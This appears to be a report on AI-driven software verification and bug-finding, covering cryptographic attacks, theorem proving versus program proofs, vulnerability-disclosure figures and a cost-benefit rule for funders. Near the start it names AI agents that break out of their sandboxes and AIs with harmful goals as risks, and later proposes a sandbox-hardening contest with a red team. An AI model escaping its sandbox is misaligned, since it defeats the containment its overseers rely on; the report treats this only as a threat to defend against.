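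Newer schemes have also come under attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM. Microsoft, Amazon and Cryspen have worked to verify implementations of ML-KEM. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, one paper gives a faster quantum attack on some of the problems behind ML-KEM, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM one of the strongest schemes available, but has less long-term confidence in the structured lattices it relies on. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

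Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* says the warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's published papers, and that its significance was unclear.

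Finding such weaknesses can make people safer if defenders learn of them first and replace the affected schemes in time. The replacements need new code, which can contain new bugs, so mathematical progress in cryptography gives engineers more software to verify.

The claim that software verification matters more than mathematical theorem proving is well supported for hacking, stolen weights and agents that break out of their sandboxes. It is much weaker for the risk that an AI has harmful goals. Neither kind of proof currently addresses that risk, and theory might one day help with it more than verified software can.

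### A theorem and a ledger

The second claim depends on how the two kinds of proof differ. Euclid's theorem about primes is a good example from mathematics:

> for every number n, there is a prime p larger than n

The proof needs one idea, which is to look at n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. This number is larger than 1, so it has a prime factor p. If p were no larger than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p is larger than n. The expression n! + 1 doesn't appear in the theorem, and a prover that doesn't find it, or something similar, may fail to prove the theorem.

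Now consider a small bank that keeps a balance for each account and a running total of all its deposits:

```
deposit(a, x):      add x to balance[a] and to total
withdraw(a, x):     if balance[a] ≥ x:
                        subtract x from balance[a] and from total
transfer(a, b, x):  if balance[a] ≥ x:
                        subtract x from balance[a], add x to balance[b]
```

The bank needs a proof that *total* always equals the sum of the balances. Both are zero at the start. A deposit adds x to both, a withdrawal subtracts x from both or does nothing, and a transfer leaves both unchanged. Checking these cases completes the proof and requires no ingenuity.

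A real banking system might have 200 operations and 30 such invariants, which makes 6,000 cases to prove. Most would be easy, but the full theorem includes a formal model of every operation, so even its statement could fill a book. An agent must keep track of which facts it has proved and find the right one among thousands. Mathematicians would call most of these proofs boring, and a prover that is very good at finding one brilliant idea may still be bad at organising thousands of routine proofs.

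The definitions also come from different places. Lean's library Mathlib already defines primes and factorials and includes a proof that every number above 1 has a prime factor, but no library defines this bank's *transfer*. The non-profit that develops Lean is building a counterpart to Mathlib for computer science, which should help with common data structures and algorithms. Some people who verify software doubt that it will help much with real programs, because they rarely want a ready-made proof.

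Euclid's theorem has also stayed the same for over two thousand years, whereas the bank may change its software next week. Suppose it decides that transfers should take a day. Money now leaves one account before it reaches the other, so the invariant becomes

> total = sum of balances + money in transit

When the invariant changes, the old proof fails, and an agent has to recheck deposits and withdrawals even though their code hasn't changed. Speed therefore matters more than it does in mathematics. A programmer who changes the code ten times a day cannot wait three days for each proof, as a mathematician may for a proof of a famous conjecture.

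### The Curry–Howard correspondence

People who expect mathematical provers to master software often appeal to the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches statements with types and proofs with programs. A type describes a kind of data, such as a number or a list. A proof of "A implies B" corresponds to a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of "A and B" corresponds to a pair containing a proof of each. The program

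```
swap(x, y) = (y, x)
```

is therefore a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A". A proof by induction corresponds to a function that calls itself on smaller inputs, as insertion sort does. Lean uses this correspondence directly: its kernel checks a proof by checking that a program has the right type.

If proofs are programs, it is tempting to conclude that an AI that can prove theorems can also produce verified software. An AI that could prove every provable statement could indeed prove the ones about software. But the correspondence doesn't tell it which statement to prove. In most programming languages, a sorting function simply has the type

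```
sort : list → list
```

As a logical statement, the type of a function from lists to lists means roughly "if there is a list, there is a list". Insertion sort proves this, and so does a function that always returns the empty list. Lean can express the full sorting specification as a type, but someone has to write it.

The correspondence also doesn't make the two kinds of proof equally easy to find. The prime theorem and the bank's invariant are both statements in Lean, but proving the theorem takes an unexpected idea, while proving the invariant takes thousands of routine steps. Most existing software isn't written in a language like Lean, so an agent has to reason about it through a formal model.

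### What the long proofs of 2026 show about transfer

The difference in length has held up worst. The company Math Inc used AI to complete formal proofs about sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill a space, and those proofs came to hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. Researchers who want separate work on software concede that this counts against their view, because the agents probably had to manage a huge number of lemmas, just as they would for a large program. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even longer, at more than twice the length of DeepMind's proofs about Signal.

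So an AI can learn to organise very long proofs by doing mathematics, but it gets less practice with goals that change. The statement about sphere packing was fixed before the agents started, and it will not change later in a way that requires them to redo the proof.

The large code proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence of transfer. Claude and Gemini 4, the models that wrote them, are general-purpose and also strong in mathematics, so software verification evidently doesn't require a separate kind of AI. But these models were also trained on enormous amounts of ordinary code, so their success doesn't show how much the mathematics contributed. To find out, a laboratory could give two copies of a model the same amount of extra training, one on mathematical proofs and the other on proofs about software, and then test both on unfamiliar programs. Galois wants to build benchmarks to determine which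 parts of verification improve simply because AI models get better and which need special tools or training.

Harmonic first developed its agent Aristotle for mathematics. In Logical Intelligence's results, Aristotle did much better on small programming tasks than on tasks from real software projects. The tasks from real projects may simply be harder for every system, but the gap is also consistent with mathematical skill carrying over well to short, clean problems and less completely to messy ones.

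Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the verification company &Truth, points to the recent breakthroughs in mathematics and tells Metz, "We can apply the same formal methods to verifying software." Metz reports that training AI for code verification is nevertheless significantly harder, and that software is much messier than mathematics. Both can be right, because the same proof checker can check the bank's invariant and Euclid's theorem, but training an AI on banking software requires thousands of realistic programs with good specifications, and few exist.

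The second claim is therefore right that mathematical progress won't be enough for software verification, but wrong if it means that such progress contributes little. A better mathematician could have shortened DeepMind's search for proofs about Signal, but the team spent most of its effort on the specifications. In the bank example, no theorem can determine whether money in transit belongs to the sender or the recipient, so someone still has to decide.

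## Deciding how much to invest, and in what

Even where verification would make software safer, a funder has to ask whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. The usual case for verification starts from the claim that AI models now find bugs faster than people fix them. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs, instead of fixing them one patch at a time. Every user of a shared library would benefit from such a proof, but the maintainers would bear most of the cost, so nobody writes it unless someone else pays.

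### Bugs found and bugs fixed

The best-known evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the results up to 22 May 2026. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, later counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger, and Infosecurity Magazine reports the figures for 2 November.

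| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,083 |
| Fixed | 97 | 217 |

In a little over five months, the scans added almost 15,000 candidates while the number of known fixes rose by 120. In November, 4,866 of the reported bugs were still open.

Dividing fixes by candidates would exaggerate the problem, because some candidates aren't bugs. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates by May and confirmed 1,726. Echo, the security vendor that compiled the May figures, warns that the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample. Mythos's severity ratings also tended to be too high, as they were for 13 of the 27 findings that had received CVE numbers.

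The count of fixes is probably too low. According to Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic*, Anthropic said in May that developers fix some bugs without announcing it, and that most reports were still early in the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw. By November, the 90-day period explains less of the low count. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to its ledger and marked only 15 more as fixed.

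Companies that own their code fix it much faster. Galois reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) says Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October update, about 14 times a normal month. The blog post *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

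So people can fix bugs at roughly the speed of AI when an employer pays them to. Open source doesn't have enough people to check reports and to write, review and release patches. This supports funding open-source security, but it supports paying maintainers at least as much as paying for proofs.

The delays matter more than they used to, because a second AI model will often find the same bug. For this reason, Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 in January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). After a patch is released, users still have to install it. Hackaday describes a flaw in how Linux opens network connections that could let a stranger take over some servers. The kernel's developers released a fix that changed four lines in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and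 Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux, were still working on their own versions.

There is less evidence that attackers are using the flaws that AI finds. Garrity could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general (Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Garrity concluded that the newest models were helping defenders more than attackers. The count ends in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the stronger models released later that year.

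### One hole or a whole class

Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's funding programme, calls finding and patching bugs "a cat-and-mouse game" in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. She supports it anyway, because attackers often need to chain several bugs, and each fix makes that harder. She worries that better models help attackers and defenders about equally, while only defenders have to test fixes, make them work with old systems and install them within limits on downtime.

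How much patching can achieve depends on how many bugs the scans miss. Suppose a library has 100 exploitable bugs, each scan has an 80% chance of finding any given bug, and the maintainers fix everything it finds. If the scans are independent, an average of 0.8 bugs remain after three scans, and there is a 45% chance that none do. After five scans, that chance is 97%, so a proof would add little.

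Real scans are not independent, though. If three of the 100 bugs are of a kind the model always misses, they will survive any number of scans, and an attacker with a different model may find them. Programmers also add new bugs when they change the code. A proof of memory safety rules out the memory errors that scans miss, and it fails if a later change adds one, whereas a scan has to find the new bug.

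The size of the bug class also matters. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts memory-safety bugs at 70% of all security vulnerabilities, so proving memory safety, a fairly weak property, could exclude most of the serious bugs in a typical C library. The remaining 30% would still need patches, and so would the code outside the proof, where seL4's developers still find defects. Galois, which sells formal verification, therefore overstates the benefit when it calls the process "the last patch you need".

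### Why users don't pay for it themselves

Suppose 10,000 companies use a free library, and each expects to lose £500 a year to the library's memory errors, for a total of £5 million a year. A £3 million proof that removed these errors would pay for itself in about seven months. But a company that paid for it alone would need 6,000 years to recover the money, so each company waits for another to pay.

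The maintainers have even less reason to pay. They lose little when someone attacks a user, and they would have to keep the proof up to date. AI makes the proof cheaper without changing who benefits. If the cost fell to £30,000, a single company in this example would still need 60 years to recover it, although a charity or a large user might readily pay it.

The argument is much weaker for software that a company sells or runs itself. Microsoft loses customers if Windows is insecure, and it has already paid for proofs about its cryptographic library. A grant for such code might only replace money the company would have spent anyway.

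### What else the same money could buy

Finding bugs with AI is now cheap compared with proving that none remain. Hackaday reports that OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel in October 2026 for about $1.2 million in computing charges. The search found 2,300 candidate bugs, reproduced 1,700 of them, and produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user administrator access. If it covered all of Linux's roughly 40 million lines, it cost about 3 cents a line.

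Ho and colleagues estimated that proofs about cryptographic code in Rust cost a few dollars a line. At $3 a line, a proof about a 50,000-line library would cost $150,000, as much as 100 scans at $1,500 each. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have searched only part of the kernel and a proof about old C code may cost more. A funder should still expect a proof to cost far more than a scan, and should ask what the proof would achieve that ten scans and a full-time engineer would not.

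The published estimate for patching all of open source is too uncertain to budget with. *Patching all security relevant open source software* estimates a median cost of about $1.9 billion for having AI find and fix most vulnerabilities, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. A few extremely expensive scenarios raise the mean to about $140 billion. The estimate leaves out human reviewers, project setup, testing, and bugs that appear only when several programs interact. It also starts from the prices of an old model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The median would pay for almost 1,600 searches like OpenAI's, which suggests that computing charges may be less of an obstacle than the human work the estimate leaves out.

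For new code, a memory-safe language such as Rust is usually the cheapest way to prevent memory errors, because the compiler rejects most of them without anyone having to write a proof. Such a language does not prevent logic bugs, and its memory-safety guarantee depends on the compiler being correct. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic found that the Rust compiler could accept supposedly safe code that reads memory the program has already released.

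Existing C code is harder because someone has to rewrite it without losing behaviour that users rely on. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* explicitly leaves open whether verification or rewriting gives a better return. A funder could find out by asking for quotes for both on the same small library, which would cost less than commissioning a study.

Another option is to leave the bugs in place but make the code harder to reach. Anthropic had Claude look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects, and it reported 493 issues (Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026)). In 94 cases, a combination of settings turned off a security control without warning. One of these conflicts was 21 years old and let anyone connect to a server that was supposed to require a certificate.

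The OpenSSH server contained about 4,500 lines of experimental code that a stranger could reach even if the administrator had disabled the feature it implemented, because the server read the stranger's key before checking whether it accepted keys of that type. The developers moved the check, but Claude found two ways around the new version, so they had to change the code again. Together, the changes cut the amount of code that strangers can reach before login by about a fifth.

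TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* quotes Anthropic's argument that such a change reduces the risk from all the unknown bugs in that code at once, including any that attackers already use. Proofs have the same advantage over patches, but they take much more effort than this change, which leaves the bugs in place for anyone who can still reach the code. The change also makes later verification easier. If the work grows with the square of the code's size, verifying four fifths of the code takes 64% of the effort of verifying all of it.

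### The test on 21 known bugs

The 21-bug test mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which compares several ways of using AI to find logic bugs. For each bug and method, Claude had three runs of up to 1,000 inputs each. It got credit if an input made the old and repaired versions of a library behave differently.

Given only the code, Claude found 11 bugs by reviewing it and eight by writing informal correctness proofs. When the researchers also told Claude which rule the code was supposed to obey, it found 20 by review and 21 by writing proofs. AI-assisted fuzzing found no bugs without the rule and one with it.

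These scores measure bug-finding. An informal correctness proof is an argument in ordinary language that code obeys a rule, and Claude can find a bug by noticing that a step doesn't hold. No proof checker checks the argument. A score of 21 out of 21 therefore doesn't show that the libraries obey the rules on every input, or that they contain no other bugs. The same runs exposed the 316 additional bugs. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127.

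For a funder, the most useful result is that supplying the rule almost doubled what code review found, without any formal proof. So a grant that pays maintainers to write down what their code must do can improve security even if nobody ever verifies the code. The experiment probably overstates this benefit, because the researchers already knew about the bugs and supplied exactly the rule that the code broke. A maintainer who writes down 200 rules will include many that the code already obeys.

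AI models are also getting better at inferring the rules. When reviewing code without the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from memory, since the newer models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model could recall, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

### Who already pays for verification

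Britain's ARIA has the clearest public programme. Its £20 million call offers £2.5–3.5 million to each team that builds verified components, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further £2–3 million for the red team that attacks them. The work runs in eight-week sprints, so teams can choose harder targets as AI improves. ARIA accepts applications continuously and reviews them every quarter. The whole Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, including money for long-term research on tools.

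That is small compared with other public spending on security. In October 2026, the British government announced £130 million for new projects to defend critical infrastructure and the wider economy against cyberattacks, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

In the United States, DARPA paid for the HACMS helicopter from 2012 to 2017 and for the attempt to specify PDF. HACMS did not lead to broad adoption, so another impressive demonstration would probably add less than getting one verified component into software people already use.

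Several companies are also developing AI for verification. Theorem worked with Anthropic on the proofs about 123 libraries, and Harmonic makes the proof agent Aristotle. Metz names &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence as startups that want to verify the world's software with Lean. All of them stand to profit if people believe verification is now practical. They may still be right, but a funder should ask for results on code the company didn't choose. Since they need paying customers, they also have little reason to maintain a volunteer's library for years.

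### What extra money adds

A funder who pays for what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would do anyway adds nothing. These companies already verify popular open-source code, and since October Anthropic has offered maintainers free scans. The scans seem good. In a trial of 97 serious findings, professional testers judged only one invalid and 11 duplicates (Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026)). A charity that bought its own scans of the same libraries would mostly find the same bugs.

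The free service leaves out some of the projects that most need help. It sends reports that nobody has checked, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. An overloaded maintainer needs someone to check reports and write patches, and a laboratory's model can't fully replace that person. Anthropic has a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers with this work. More money for this work would address the shortage that the Glasswing figures show.

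AI laboratories can also supply computing power more easily than most funders can. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the British government's biosecurity programme up to £200 million in free use of their models. A funder should ask for a similar donation and spend its own money on people.

Writing proofs will take fewer people. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction accepted by a blockchain can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of that work, which would leave about one day for a human. Deciding what the blockchain should guarantee has not become faster in the same way.

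Placing engineers with operators is a good use of money for this reason. A water company or a city could apply for three or four specialists to work on one of its systems for a year. The specialists could find out what the system must do by asking the people who run it, and the operator would be ready to install the result. Large manufacturers would benefit too, but they can afford to pay for specialists themselves, so grants should go first to public utilities and hospitals.

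Specification tools and libraries help every later project, and the 21-bug test suggests they also help ordinary bug-finding. The best candidates for specification are rules that many programs share, such as file formats and encryption standards.

Training takes longer to produce results. The proposals include an international research fellowship, a summer school that teaches formal methods researchers to use AI agents, and an online course of two or three months for working programmers. Banks and hospitals in Morocco, India and Mexico face the same attacks as those in the United States, so a programme that recruits only from a few famous universities would leave most of them without help. Courses should mainly teach students to judge specifications, because a beginner with an AI agent can easily produce a valid proof of something useless.

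Bounties for soundness bugs in proof checkers would suit a funder with a small budget, since one bug can affect thousands of proofs. A prize for the most secure sandbox could suit the same funder. One team would harden the sandbox and another would attack it. A public ranking might persuade AI laboratories to enter at their own expense.

Verified components are the most expensive option and the only one that directly produces software with a proof. They make sense where many systems depend on a small piece of exposed code and its owner has agreed to ship the verified version. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* distinguishes these lower-risk projects, on widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, from efforts to make AI capable of verifying programs of more than a million lines. AI laboratories have since taken on much of the AI work because it also improves their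 products, so a charity can contribute more to the smaller projects.

If a funder paid a few startups to have AI agents replace popular open-source programs with verified versions, most maintainers would probably ignore the new versions rather than learn an unfamiliar program. The new versions could also lose undocumented behaviour, as explained earlier. A funder in a hurry may still be tempted by this approach because it would be easy to organise, requiring few people and a lot of computing.

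### A rule for deciding

A grant for a verified component is worth making if it prevents more loss than it costs, and prevents more per pound than the alternatives. To apply this rule, a funder needs to estimate six numbers. The example values below are invented.

| Number | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss to all users from attacks through this code | £20 million | Incident records, insurers and large users |
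| Share that would remain after patching and other cheap measures | 50% | Repeated scans, and how quickly maintainers release fixes |
| Share of the remainder that the proof would exclude | 60% | Past vulnerabilities that the specification would have forbidden |
| Share of that loss borne by users who would install the verified version | 30% | Written commitments from distributors and operators |
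| Chance that nobody would do the work without the grant | 50% | AI laboratories and other funders |
| Years for which someone will maintain the proof | 5 | The maintainers' plans |

Multiplying the first five numbers gives the expected benefit per year:

> £20 million × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = £0.9 million

Over five years that is £4.5 million. If the work costs £3 million (a typical ARIA award) and repairs to the proof cost another £200,000 a year, the total is £4 million, so the grant is barely worth making.

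The result is very sensitive to adoption. If the users who install the verified version bear 10% of the loss instead of 30%, the benefit falls to £1.5 million and the grant loses money. The break-even point is about 27%. Halving the £3 million price would improve the result by £1.5 million, less than raising adoption from 30% to 45% would. A funder should therefore discuss adoption with distributors before negotiating the price with provers.

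The funder must also compare the proof with the next best use of the money. Suppose two engineers could help the same maintainers check reports and release patches for £250,000 a year, and this would prevent a further 5% of the £20 million loss. With the same 50% chance that nobody else would pay for them, the expected benefit is £500,000 a year, or £2 for every £1 spent. The proof returns about £1.13 per £1, so the funder should pay for the engineers first.

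Their work would then leave less for the proof to prevent. The 50% in the table would fall to 45%, and the benefit of the proof would fall to £4.05 million, barely more than its cost. The order could easily be reversed for a library where scans keep missing serious bugs and a large distributor has promised to ship the verified version.

The same comparison determines how much to spend in total. A funder should keep adding verification projects until the best one left returns less per pound than paying maintainers, reducing exposure or moving code to a safer language. Nobody has published returns for all of these, so a budget for the next five years would be mostly guesswork.

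A funder that pays in stages loses less money if it guesses wrong. For the first eight weeks, it could pay for a specification that the maintainers approve, a proof of one important property, and an attack by an independent red team. It would release the next payment only if at least one distributor had agreed in writing to ship the result. If none had, the funder could give the rest of the money to the maintainers.
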